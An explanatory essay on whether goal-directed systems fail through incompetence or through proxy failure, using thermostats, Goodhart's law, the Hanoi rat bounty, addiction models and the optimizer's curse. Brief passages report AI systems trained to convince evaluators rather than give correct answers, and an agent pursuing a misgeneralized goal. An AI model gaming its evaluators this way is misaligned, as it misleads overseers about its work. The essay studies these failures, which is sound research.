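# Proxy failure and incompetence: the ways a goal-directed system can fail

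## Goals, proxies and the places where control can go wrong

A goal-directed system acts to bring about some state of affairs and corrects its course when it drifts from that state. Thermostats, animals, government departments and some AI systems are all examples. When such a system produces a bad outcome, it may have been poor at reaching its goal, or it may have reached a goal that was only a stand-in for the one somebody intended. The second problem is called proxy failure. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that takes the place of a goal that is harder to measure or state.

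Whether proxy failure really differs from incompetence is disputed. According to the *incompetence thesis*, a goal-directed system can fail only by being bad at reaching its own goal. The question matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because greater ability should reduce faults caused by incompetence but may not reduce faults in the goal.

### The feedback loop

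The simplest goal-directed systems are feedback controllers. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) describes a control system as a device that keeps some measurable property of its environment at or near a set value, despite other influences that would change it. Kennaway adds that the device must draw on a source of energy to do this, which excludes objects like a nail that also keep things in place.

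*Feedback Systems*, a textbook draft by Åström and Murray (2006), describes the controller's work as a cycle of sensing, comparing, computing and acting. In a room thermostat, a sensor measures the temperature. The device compares the reading with the *set point*, the temperature on the dial, and the difference between the two is the error. The heating comes on if the reading is too low and goes off if it is too high. The sensor then measures the resulting temperature, and the cycle starts again.

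Even a thermostat can be better or worse at its job. Heating systems and sensors respond with a delay, so a thermostat that waits for the error to reach zero before switching the heater off will overshoot. Åström and Murray explain that a good thermostat switches it off a little early.

### Three cold rooms

Suppose that a tenant wants a bedroom at 20°C and finds it at 16°C. Three different faults could be responsible.

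In the first bedroom, the heater is too weak. The dial is set to 20° and the sensor correctly reads 16°, but the heater is already running at full power and the walls lose heat as fast as it supplies it. In the second bedroom, the dial is also set to 20°, but the sensor sits next to a lamp and reads 4° too high. When the air is at 16°, the sensor reads 20°, so the error is zero and the thermostat does not trigger more heating. In the third bedroom, the sensor and heater work properly, but somebody has set the dial to 16°.

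If each bedroom gets a stronger heater, the first will warm to 20, but the other two will stay at 16 as long as the sensor and the dial are unchanged. Those two may well hold 16 more steadily, which the tenant may be glad of, since the old heaters might have let them slip to 14 on a freezing night.

But perception is an ability too, like heating power. A better sensor would fix the problem in the bedroom with the lamp, but not in the one with the wrong dial setting. By that reasoning, the lamp case belongs with the weak heater, as a case of a thermostat that was not good enough at its task.

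If the goal of the thermostat beside the lamp is a reading of 20, it has reached its goal, even though the bedroom is cold. This description fits *perceptual control theory*, a psychological theory which treats behaviour as a means of controlling perceptions. In *Perceptual Control Theory*, Spiracular, Vladimir_Nesov and Ruby write that control systems optimize for the perception of a state and not for the state itself. They also report doubts about whether the theory is valid for minds. It does fit a thermostat, which is wired to compare only its reading with the set temperature. Nothing inside such a simple device settles whether its goal is the reading or the temperature of the room, because it has no other information about the room that could show the reading to be wrong.

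### Intended goal, specified objective, internal goal, outcome

We need four terms to explain the cold bedrooms. The *intended goal* is what the designer or principal (the person or body on whose behalf the system acts) wants to happen. The *specified objective* is the metric, reward or instruction that people use to train, select or direct the system. The *internal goal* is the state that the system's own processes work to bring about. The *outcome* is what happens.

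There can be a gap between each of these and the next. *Misspecification* is a gap between the intended goal and the specified objective. *Goal misgeneralization* is a gap between the specified objective and the internal goal that training produced. This gap shows up in new situations. *Incompetence* is a failure to reach the internal goal because of weak perception, prediction, planning or action, when a more able system would have reached it. A thermostat that fails to heat a house during a power cut is not incompetent, because a better thermostat would have failed too.

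*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives an exact definition of misspecification. Let *x* be a prompt and *y* a language model's answer. The function *r\**(*x*, *y*) is the true value of the answer to developers, which nobody can observe. Training therefore uses a substitute, *r̃*(*x*, *y*), which developers build from human ratings, labels from other AI systems or automatic checks. The reward is misspecified whenever *r̃* ranks some answers differently from *r\**. By this definition, a reward that was ten points too high on every answer would be harmless, since the ranking would not change. A constant error of 4° is enough to make a thermostat fail, however, because a thermostat has to reach a fixed temperature.

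The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates misspecification with an experiment in which researchers gave AI systems feedback on their answers. The researchers wanted correct answers, but the feedback rewarded answers that looked correct to human evaluators. The systems became better at convincing the evaluators but did not give correct answers more often.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define goal misgeneralization as a learned program that "competently pursues an undesired goal" that worked well in training but works badly in new situations. A thermostat is not a clean example, because nobody trains it. The standard example is a game-playing agent. Researchers trained it on levels where a coin always lay in the same place, then tested it on levels where they had moved the coin. The agent ignored the coin and went to the old location. *Superintelligent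 Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that the reward was correct, because the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin. But the agent had learned to go to the end of the level, which in training always meant collecting the coin.

Researchers do not quite agree on what causes this. Shah and colleagues hold that it can happen even when the specification is correct. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, traces it to an incomplete specification. The two accounts are compatible if one separates the reward rule from the training examples. The rule was correct on every level, but the training levels never put the coin and the end of the level in different places, so the agent had no evidence about which of the two mattered.

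Under one of its two descriptions, the bedroom with the lamp resembles the coin game. An installer who tested the thermostat by day, with the lamp off, would have found that its reading matched the air temperature, because the two differed only in the evening, when the lamp was on.

| Case | Intended goal | Specified objective | Internal goal | Outcome | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak heater | Air at 20°C | Dial at 20 | Air at 20 | Air at 16 | Incompetence |
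| Sensor by a lamp | Air at 20°C | Dial at 20 | Air at 20, or a reading of 20 | Air at 16, reading of 20 | Incompetence, or a gap between objective and internal goal |
| Wrong dial setting | Air at 20°C | Dial at 16 | Air at 16 | Air at 16 | Misspecification |
| Moved coin | Collect the coin | Reward for collecting the coin | Reach the end of the level | End of the level, no coin | Goal misgeneralization |

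A trained agent can also fail as the weak heater does, by acting incompetently outside its training conditions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls this *capability misgeneralization*. An agent that blundered about on the new levels and arrived nowhere would be an example. The distinction matters for repairs because a fix for one failure can worsen the other. Suppose an agent plans with a transition model, which predicts the results of its actions, and a reward model, which scores those results. Improving the predictions should reduce capability misgeneralization. But if the reward model has a systematic bias, the same improvement can make goal misgeneralization worse, as the stronger heater did in the bedrooms, because the agent now plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

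Older schemes had fewer parts. In 2018 DeepMind researchers distinguished an ideal specification (the designers' wishes), a design specification (the blueprint) and a revealed specification (the behaviour), as Analytics India Magazine reported. Behaviour alone is a poor guide to the internal goal. The thermostat with the weak heater and the thermostat with the wrong dial setting both leave the room at 16 degrees, and they behave differently only when somebody changes the heater. Inspecting the system doesn't always reveal the goal either. Kennaway points out that the set value of an industrial controller may be a visible dial, while in a living organism it is somewhere inside and may be hard to discover. A trained neural network is more like the organism in this respect.

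### What Goodhart's law says

The best-known statement about proxies comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks increasingly tried to control inflation by targeting an intermediate quantity, the money supply. The British economist Charles Goodhart, in an entry that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), recounts that each country tended to choose the measure of money that had so far had the most stable relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 could account for some of that, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

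At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart stated the observation as a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". By his own account the line was a joke, and it rested on limited empirical observation without deeper analysis.

Two decades later, Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern produced the version most people know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version changes more than the wording, because it mentions only one quantity, whereas Goodhart's sentence concerns a relationship between two, one that the authorities can steer and another that they care about.

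Taken literally, the popular version of Goodhart's law is false of thermostats. A thermostat targets the temperature it measures, and that temperature remains an excellent measure of how warm the room is. Davies uses this example in *goodhart as epistemologist* to defend the original version, which the thermostat doesn't contradict because it targets the thing that matters rather than a proxy. Davies also gives the example of smallpox, where the number of infections is a very good measure of progress towards eliminating the disease, whether or not it is a target. Central banks have similarly moved away from proxies and now mostly target inflation itself.

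A good thermostat removes the correlation between hot radiators and warm rooms, as Goodhart's original wording would lead one to expect. Kennaway simulated a simple controller that adjusts its output in proportion to the error while a random disturbance pushes the controlled variable about. Over 1,000 seconds of simulated time, the correlation between the output and the variable it directly controlled was 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation between the output and the disturbance was −0.999, although the two had no direct connection. In a house, this means that fuel consumption follows the weather outside almost perfectly but gives almost no information about the temperature indoors. The thermostat still works because it depends on the radiator's power to heat the room, a causal link that remains when the correlation is gone.

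A thermostat has Goodhart's problem if its sensor is mounted directly above the radiator. The heat reaches the sensor before it reaches the bed, and the harder the heater works, the less the reading reflects the temperature in the rest of the room. The lamp also distorts the reading, but it would do so whether or not anyone was trying to control the temperature, whereas here the attempt at control causes the distortion. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, observe that the term has since come to be used more broadly, perhaps to the point of ambiguity, and sort the effects it now covers into four kinds.

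### The rats of Hanoi

Proxies cause more trouble when the thing under control can respond to the incentive. In 1902 rats had colonized Hanoi's new sewers, and the French authorities feared they would bring bubonic plague into the city. The historian Michael Vann, who studied the episode in colonial archives, recounts what followed in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, an interview with Franceschini. The city offered a bounty of a few cents for each rat tail delivered to the police. Official forms from April to July recorded a few hundred dead rats a day at first, then often between 7,000 and 14,000, and on one day more than 20,000. After three months officials discovered that residents were farming rats, cutting off their tails and releasing them to breed. Smugglers were also bringing in rats from all over Tonkin, the surrounding region.

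In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) use the episode to introduce four terms that they apply to economies, brains and animal courtship. A *regulator* is the part of a system that pursues a goal by influencing others through feedback, in this case the colonial government. The *goal* is the state the regulator seeks to establish, which here was fewer rats. An *agent* is whatever the regulator rewards or selects, and need not be conscious. In Hanoi the agents were the people who brought in the tails. The *proxy* is the output or property of the agents that the regulator uses to approximate its goal, here the rat tails.

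John and colleagues point out that officials paid by the tail because a continuous census of rats was not feasible, and even a perfect census would not have shown whom to pay. They argue that pressure towards proxy failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is also complex enough to contain ways of producing the proxy that do not serve the goal. Hunting rats yields tails and reduces the rat population, but farming them yields tails more cheaply and increases it. When the programme ended, the farmed rats, now worthless, went free and the population surged.

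The rat farmers were competent. They wanted money and found an efficient way to earn it, and if they had been more skilled, Hanoi would have had more rats. The officials are harder to judge. A shrewder administration might have foreseen the farms, but John and colleagues argue that a perfect proxy in a complex society would require predicting every consequence of everything an agent might do, which no regulator can do. The verdict also depends on whether failure is defined by the government's standard or the farmers'. The same difficulty arises for the thermostat with its dial at 16 and the agent that ran past the coin, since both did what their internal goals required. Whether misspecification and goal misgeneralization count as failures of the system, as incompetence does, therefore depends on whose standard is used.

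## The argument that a system can fail only through incompetence

If the only standard that counts is a system's own goal, then the rat farmers of Hanoi did not fail, and neither did the thermostat with its dial at 16. The incompetence thesis generalizes that thought. It has no canonical text, but one can reconstruct an argument for it from four premises:

1. Failure is always failure by some standard.
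2. The only standard that belongs to a system is its internal goal.
3. A system that reaches its internal goal has not failed.
4. A system that misses its internal goal, when the task was possible and bad luck was not the cause, was not able enough.

If all four are true, a system can fail only because it lacks ability. Someone may still have set the dial wrongly or written a bad reward, but that is the person's mistake rather than a failure of the system.

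Different writers accept different parts of this argument, and some would reject its conclusion. In *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, a commentary on the paper by John and colleagues, Pernu (2024) holds that we can speak of failure only when actual and desired outcomes differ, and then asks whose desires count. John and colleagues agree in their reply that proxy failure always depends on which regulator, goal and agent one picks out.

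They also answer a commentator, Nonacs, who comes close to saying that only the system's own goal matters. Many biologists treat a peacock's tail as a proxy for the male's quality. Nonacs objects that the peahen's true goal is to have fit offspring, and that a son with a splendid tail will attract mates. A peahen who picks the showiest male has therefore achieved her goal, even if the tail indicates nothing else about him. The link between missing a goal and lacking ability goes back to Socrates.

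### Anscombe, Hume and Socrates

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, imagines a man going round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words, but if the detective's list does not match the basket, the mistake is in the list, whereas if the shopper's list does not match, the mistake is in what he did. Thompson (1998), in the encyclopedia entry *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, explains the difference by how each man would correct his mistake: the detective would change his list, and the shopper would change the contents of his basket. Anscombe remarks that a shopper who has brought home margarine instead of butter does not correct the error by altering the word on the list. Frost (2012) later developed this distinction between mistakes in judgement and mistakes in performance into a general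 account of intentional action.

The incompetence thesis requires that a bad result always count against the performance and never against the goal. Anscombe's example suggests this, but she places the mistake in the performance only when the mismatch between list and basket is the whole mistake. She also notes that the list may express the man's own intention or be an order from his wife. Suppose his wife needs butter for a cake but writes "margarine" by accident. If the man comes back with margarine, he has performed perfectly, and the mistake is in the list.

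David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), held that reason discovers facts and finds means but does not supply ends. A desire can be unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or if the person chooses means that will not work, and even then the fault strictly lies in the judgement. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. On this view, a system that pursues a strange goal efficiently is not reasoning badly. Hume could still condemn such a goal morally, because he traced moral condemnation to sentiment. He therefore supports the thesis only for failures of reasoning.

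In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody willingly chooses what they believe to be worse. People who seem to give in to a pleasure have misjudged its size, because nearby pleasures, like nearby objects, look larger than distant ones. A skill of measurement would correct the error. On his view, everybody wants what is good, so every bad choice is a mistake about what is good. A related modern claim is that people act intentionally only "under the guise of the good". Frey (2016), in *Action, Practical Knowledge, and the Good*, counts this among the best-known tenets of Anscombe's book, but reports that many philosophers reject it because they think people often do things intentionally without seeing them as good.

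Hume and Socrates support the thesis in different ways. Suppose a man eats a whole box of chocolates although he knows he will be sick. Hume would say that he wanted the chocolates and got them, so there was nothing wrong with his reasoning. According to Socrates, he wanted his own good and miscalculated, so better knowledge would have stopped him. Neither account allows that he pursued the wrong goal. But Hume takes the man's goal to be whatever he went for, while Socrates takes it to be his own good, which he may not have had in mind at all. A defender of the thesis who can switch between these two conceptions of a goal can answer any counterexample.

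### Standards other than the system's own

Doctors judge organs by their function. On a common account in the philosophy of biology, an organ's function is the effect for which natural selection preserved it. A biological system can achieve its internal goal and still fail at its function. When an immune system attacks the joints, its cells recognize a target, multiply and destroy it, perhaps very effectively. Doctors still call the result a disease, because the immune system's function is to protect the body.

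This standard belongs to the immune system in a clear sense, since it comes from the system's own history and not from an onlooker's wishes. A defender of the thesis can reply that protecting the body is not a goal of the cells. That is true, but it only repeats that a function is not an internal goal, and gives no reason to ignore functions.

Judging whole animals by their function does lead to odd conclusions. Soares (2023), in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, discusses primates that became clever enough to invent condoms. Evolution had selected them for passing on their genes, but Soares points out that they were never trying to do that, so they did not misapply a goal they held. Contraception is a failure by the standard of reproductive function, but few people who use it would agree, and it is hard to see why they should.

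The obvious alternative to judging an artefact by its internal goal is to judge it by its designer's purpose. Soares dislikes the term "misgeneralization" because it suggests that an AI has wrongly extended some concept of its own. In a comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes replied that the "mis-" can express the programmer's standard. A programmer will say that her software did something wrong when it does something other than what she meant it to do. Byrnes first described this as behaviour that makes the programmer unhappy, then corrected it to behaviour that departs from what she intended. A banking program that accurately reports its programmer's balance may make her very unhappy even though it does what she intended.

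The designer's purpose seems a better standard for judging a thermostat than the device's own setting. People buy thermostats to keep rooms comfortable, and a tenant in a cold bedroom has no reason to care that the device has reached its set temperature.

Pernu remarks that one system's failure is another's success. On this view the rat farmers can count as successful, but that doesn't support the thesis, because if failure depends on the point of view, nothing gives the system's own point of view priority over the designer's. Pernu proposes judging failure from the standpoint of a larger system that contains both of the competing ones. John and colleagues answer that this standpoint is sometimes the wrong one to use. A company may raise its profits by getting its customers addicted, and in that case, they argue, the individual's aims should come before the market's.

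They conclude that there is no single correct goal, but they think the choice of goal still matters. If predators on a neighbouring island caught the peacocks with above-average tails, the birds there would spend less energy on display and be fitter on average. Nonacs's peahen may have succeeded, but her population would have done better without the competition over tails.

The claim that a system's internal goal is the only standard for judging it is therefore too strong. One can still defend the weaker thesis that incompetence is the only way a system can fail by the standard of its internal goal.

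### Addiction

Even the weaker form is of little use unless one can say what the internal goal is, and in addiction that is hard.

John and colleagues describe addiction as proxy failure inside the brain. They treat dopamine, one of the brain's signalling chemicals, as one of its proxies for value, and link it more to wanting something than to enjoying it. Bursts of dopamine accompany unexpected rewards and strengthen the neural representations of whatever led to the rewards. The person then gives more attention, time and energy to the things with stronger representations, which normally contributes to their welfare. A drug that acts directly on dopamine strengthens the representations of drug use whether or not the drug does any good. The brain also becomes less sensitive to dopamine, so the person needs larger doses, and other activities lose their appeal.

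Pernu observes that this is a success for the dopamine system, which is functioning as it should. It looks like a failure when one considers the whole person and their long-term goals. Pernu adds that it may not look like a failure even then if the addict is willing.

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, go much further and argue that even strong addictions are usually rational. In their model, a person gets utility *u*(*y*, *c*, *S*) at each moment, where *c* is consumption of the addictive good, *y* is consumption of everything else, and *S* is a stock that builds up with past consumption of *c* and fades at a rate *δ*. The person discounts future utility at a rate *σ* and chooses the plan that maximizes lifetime utility within a budget. If the good is harmful, a larger stock lowers later utility and earnings, and the person takes that loss into account when deciding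 how much to consume.

Becker and Murphy call a good potentially addictive for somebody if consuming more of it now leads that person to consume more later. Write *a* for the amount by which the stock increases the appeal of another dose, and *b* for the rate at which the harm from each further addition to the stock grows. The good is then potentially addictive when

(*σ* + 2*δ*)*a* > *b*.

A high *σ* makes the condition easier to meet, so people who care little about the future are more prone to harmful addictions. The model sets no upper limit on *σ*. Becker and Murphy acknowledge that their concept of rationality is weak, so a sufficiently impatient person can ignore the future altogether and still count as rational.

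Becker and Murphy answer two obvious objections. The first is that many addicts are miserable. On their account, events such as a divorce or a death made these people miserable before they became addicted, and they would be unhappier still without the drug. The second is that many addicts say they want to stop but cannot. Becker and Murphy compare them to single people who say they want to marry but are unable to. On this reading, such people mean that they will change when they find a way to raise the long-term benefits far enough above the short-term losses.

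An addict of this kind has reached their internal goal and has not failed. John and colleagues, following the economist Geoffrey Hodgson, object that the approach rules out proxy failure in the brain by assumption. That is a little unfair as a criticism of the whole theory, because the theory makes predictions that could have turned out false. One is that smokers will cut down as soon as they learn that cigarettes are going to cost more. Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, tested this with monthly data on cigarette consumption and with tax increases that American states had enacted but not yet put into effect. Consumption fell before the taxes rose, which shows that smokers do look ahead.

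Gruber and Köszegi then changed one assumption, giving smokers preferences that are inconsistent over time, like those of somebody who decides every evening to quit the next day and every morning prefers to put it off. The revised model in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* makes the same predictions about forward-looking behaviour but has very different policy implications, because smokers now harm their later selves and a tax could reduce that harm. Gruber and Köszegi prefer this model partly because smokers look for devices to help them control themselves, which a person carrying out a consistent plan would not need.

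The two models correspond to two ideas of what a person prefers. In *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) define revealed preferences as the tastes that would explain a person's observed actions, and normative preferences as the person's actual interests. They list five circumstances where the two are likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose effects are spread over time. Complexity and inexperience fit the incompetence thesis well, since a more able or better-informed chooser would cope with them. The effect of time is harder to classify, because a smoker may know all the risks and still smoke.

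Addiction can count as incompetence, much as Socrates thought, only if the smoker's internal goal is their long-term welfare. One could then argue that the smoker fails for lack of self-control, which is an ability. John and colleagues themselves note that most people consciously restrain such impulses every day. Becker and Murphy's addict, by contrast, succeeds because the goal is whatever best explains the addict's choices.

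Brain chemistry may not decide between them either. Ainslie (2024), another commentator, argues that addictions and adaptive choices depend on the same kind of reward and differ only in their course over time. If so, one can recognize an addiction as a failure only by comparing its short-term and long-term effects. People can make that comparison at least some of the time, which is a good reason to judge addiction by their long-term aims, but the incompetence thesis itself gives no reason for or against doing so.

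### The sensor by the lamp

The thermostat beside the lamp raises the same difficulty without involving psychology. If its goal is to keep the air at the set temperature, it controls the temperature badly, but if its goal is to keep its own reading there, the fault is in the choice of goal. The premise that a system which reaches its goal has not failed therefore gives opposite results for the same device, depending on which goal we assign it.

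A more capable thermostat could show which description is right. Suppose it had a second sensor on the far wall, showing 16, and enough computing power to work out why the two readings differed. If it then discounted the sensor by the lamp and turned on the heating, its processes would be working towards a warm room, and the original fault would have been one of perception. If it kept holding the first sensor at 20, its goal would more likely be the reading itself. An ordinary thermostat can't detect the discrepancy, so we can use whichever description is more convenient.

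Some useful distinctions do not depend on that choice. John and colleagues separate *open* proxy failure, where a proxy is poor for reasons unrelated to optimizing it, from *closed* proxy failure, where optimizing the proxy makes it worse. The sensor by the lamp is an open failure, and the sensor above the radiator is a closed one. The difference matters for repairs because relying more heavily on the proxy may help when the failure is open but tends to make things worse when it is closed. An engineer can tell which is happening by turning up the heating and comparing the sensor with a thermometer by the bed, without deciding what the thermostat's goal was.

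### Goals too abstract to reach or miss

All of this assumes that the goal is definite enough that someone can tell whether an outcome meets it. Fernández-Dols (2024), in *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies*, denies that goals are usually this definite. Proxies work for goals that people can check physically, such as establishing that a patient has died, and for goals that rules define, such as checkmate. But no concrete measure can capture abstract goals such as justice, liberty and safety, so Fernández-Dols thinks it a mistake to call their proxies successes or failures. Whether such a proxy "succeeds" depends on how willing a society is to maintain the illusion that the goal is being achieved, and such illusions can last for centuries.

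Fernández-Dols applies this to Hanoi and argues that counting dead rats was part of an attempt to build a new France in Asia, not a faulty proxy for killing rats. The attempt included French sewers, which made an ideal home for rats in a tropical climate. On this account, building a new France there was an impossible goal from the start.

If this argument is right, it damages the incompetence thesis as much as the idea of proxy failure, because a system cannot miss a goal if nothing would count as reaching it. John and colleagues think the argument goes too far. They accept that some goals should be abandoned and that proxies often serve to make those in power look legitimate, but they hold that a proxy can still approximate an ideal nobody will ever fully attain.

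They seem to have the stronger argument. A goal can rule some things out without being fully definite. People who cannot define public health can still agree that a city is worse off with more plague-carrying rats, and the tail bounty rewarded people for producing more. Misspecification is a disagreement between two rankings, so it requires only that the intended goal clearly rank some pairs of outcomes. Where the goal ranks nothing, Fernández-Dols's conclusion holds, and neither "incompetent" nor "misdirected" is a useful description.

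### A claim about the world or a definition

The premise that a missed goal shows a lack of ability looks the safest of the four because a defender can explain away any apparent counterexample. Suppose a climber who is strong enough to reach a summit turns back halfway because she cannot be bothered to go on. The defender can say that she lacked willpower, which is a kind of ability, or that the summit was no longer her goal when she turned back.

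The thesis that a system can fail only through incompetence is true by definition if nothing fixes the system's goal in advance. When a system produces a bad outcome, a defender of the thesis can choose a goal that the system reached, as Becker and Murphy do for the addict, and say that it did not fail. Or the defender can choose a goal that the system missed, as Socrates does, and say that the system lacked the ability to reach it. One of these moves is always available, so the thesis gives no information about how any particular system will behave.

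The opposite thesis has the same weakness. The blog essay *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* argues that many apparently stupid mistakes by AI systems come from wrong goals. Its main example is an imaginary military drone that shoots a child because every soldier in its training data wore a hat and the child is wearing one. The essay similarly argues that language models make up false statements because training teaches them to guess, by rewarding lucky guesses but not admissions of ignorance. A reader asked in reply what would not count as misalignment on this view, since any bug in ordinary software also departs from what its makers wanted.

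Either thesis is an empirical claim only if one establishes the system's goal and ability separately from the outcome. In *What is the alignment problem?*, Leike gives the example of a customer service representative who does not answer a question. The representative may not know the answer, or may know it but have orders not to give it. To show that the second explanation is correct, one has to prove that the representative could have answered, and it is generally very hard to prove that a system can do something it does not do.

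Once the goal and the ability are known separately, the incompetence thesis predicts that the bad outcome will go away if a system keeps its internal goal and becomes more able. "Bad" must be judged by the intended goal here, because the prediction is trivial if judged by the system's own goal. The prediction holds for the bedroom with the weak heater but not for the one with the dial at 16. A thermostat, however, cannot reflect on its dial. A system whose goal was a warm room, and which used the dial only as evidence of how warm, might detect that 16 was an unlikely choice for a shivering tenant.

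## Which kinds of proxy failure a better reasoner would avoid

If a thermostat treated its dial setting as evidence of what the tenant wanted, it would be using a proxy without confusing it with the goal. Suppose an agent wants what we want, knows that its measure is only a proxy, and reasons well about how that proxy might differ from the goal. If such an agent never suffers proxy failure, then the failures that Goodhart's law describes are mistakes in reasoning, and the incompetence thesis is right about them.

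Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants suit this test because they define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between a proxy and the goal that the optimizer itself intends. In their basic model, a regulator wants to choose states of the world by their true value, *G*, but has to use a metric, *M*, and accepts only states where *M* reaches some threshold. Raising the threshold increases the *optimization pressure*, which is how strongly the regulator selects for high values of *M*. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, illustrates all four variants with height and basketball.

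| Variant | How the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score | A scout picks the tallest candidate, who is probably not the best player |
| Extremal | At extreme values, the proxy and the goal no longer go together as they usually do | The tallest man on record, at 2.72 m, needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | The proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal | Somebody who wants to be taller takes up basketball |
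| Adversarial | Others with different goals exploit the measure | Aspiring players lie about their height |

### How far to believe a high score

In the regressional variant, the score is the true value plus a random error. Even if the errors average zero, the option with the highest score is probably worth less than its score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental variant because it affects every inexact measure.

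Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that people who take estimates at face value and choose the highest should expect disappointment, even when each estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the average disappointment is also 0.85. The disappointment grows with the number of options, and *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* puts the average at about two standard deviations for 30 options.

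Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with a *prior*, a probability distribution for what such options are usually worth. They call this "disciplined skepticism". Suppose that true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Option A scores 3, with an error variance of 1. Option B scores only 2, but its error variance is 0.25, so its score is more reliable. If *v* is the variance of the true values and *e* the variance of the error, the expected true value of an option is

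score × *v* / (*v* + *e*).

For A this gives 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, and for B it gives 2 × 1/1.25 = 1.6. Someone who maximizes the proxy picks A and expects 3 but gets 1.5 on average, while a Bayesian picks B and on average gets the expected 1.6.

The Bayesian gains only 0.1 by choosing differently, and if the two options are independent, A will still be better about 45% of the time. The Bayesian benefits mostly from not expecting 3. If both scores were equally reliable, the Bayesian would shrink them by the same factor and choose the same option as the proxy maximizer. This is why Garrabrant advises picking the highest score when the problem is purely regressional. The advice can fail when reliability varies. *AISC team report*, from the research programme AI Safety Camp, works through a case in which the typical size of the error varies randomly between actions. Very high scores then come mostly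 from the noisiest measurements, so actions with moderately good scores are worth more on average than those with the highest scores.

The choice of B also depends on the prior. If the true values had a variance above 1.25, A would have the higher expected value, and a Bayesian who assumed a variance of 1 would be too sceptical and reject the better option. One way to reduce this risk is to learn the spread of true values from many similar options, as *hierarchical* Bayesian models do. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler used such a model, and that a paper co-written by the post's author did the same a year later. Companies that run many online experiments often use the same data to choose the best version of a product and to estimate how good it is, which inflates the estimate. Corrected estimates can still be sensitive to the prior, and Mudd and colleagues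 (2025) propose a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment, partly to reduce that sensitivity.

### Extremes, interventions and opponents

Extremal failures come from trusting a pattern beyond the range in which anyone has observed it. Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons why the pattern may break. The model may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the situation itself may change at some point, as when the wind exceeds the speed a gauge was built to measure and the readings come out too low.

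A good reasoner can be careful about extreme cases without knowing what happens in them. It only needs to know that all its data came from less extreme cases, and to treat an extreme score, like option A's, as unreliable. But it can't tell from the data exactly how unreliable the score is. Garrabrant advises choosing an option that scores high but is not too far from familiar cases, which will sometimes mean passing over an extreme option that would have been excellent.

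Causal failures seem to be the clearest mistakes. Someone who knows that height helps people play basketball, and that playing doesn't make them taller, would not take up the game in order to grow. Garrabrant points out that this kind of failure disappears if one only selects cases and does not intervene, so looking among basketball players is still a good way to find tall people.

Manheim and Garrabrant are less clear about whether causal failures require a mistake. They write that this variant requires neither uncertainty nor a wrong understanding, because the regulator's own action changes the relationship, but they later attribute it to misunderstanding or lack of foresight. The two statements are compatible if we separate the collapse of a correlation from a failure to reach the goal. In one of their examples, a regulator uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills,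 which then slow the wind. A regulator who knows exactly how much the windmills slow the wind will still have an outdated model after building them, but will have built the right number, while one who ignores the effect will end up with too little electricity.

Foresight helps less against an opponent who also has it. A scout can catch a lie about height with a tape measure, and Garrabrant suggests keeping the proxy secret, though he doubts this would work against a superintelligent adversary. A commenter on Armstrong's essay *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* describes a driver who must cross ground where an enemy has placed landmines. In the simplest version, there are two roads and one mine. If the driver's choice is predictable, the enemy will mine that road, so the best plan is to toss a coin. The driver then hits the mine half the time without having made any mistake.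 A mine detector would help, but better reasoning from the same information would not.

### Uncertainty about the goal itself

In these examples the agent knew what it wanted. An AI system may also have to be uncertain about its goal, because nobody can write down everything people value. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues that this uncertainty can protect against Goodhart's law if the system takes it into account. His proposal uses *utility functions*, which assign each outcome a number for how good it is. The system considers many candidate functions, weights each by the probability that it is the right one, and chooses the action that scores highest on the weighted average. In *Uncertainty versus fuzziness versus extrapolation desiderata*, Armstrong says the approach amounts to accounting properly for all our uncertainty about our values, including uncertainty about whether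 we have missed any.

Knowing only that the proxy could be wrong does not help an agent. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong models the true goal as the proxy plus an unknown error, where each possible error is as likely as its opposite. The errors cancel on average, so the agent acts as if it trusted the proxy completely. To do better, it needs to know something about the direction of the error, for example that people are more likely to leave out something they value than to list something they don't.

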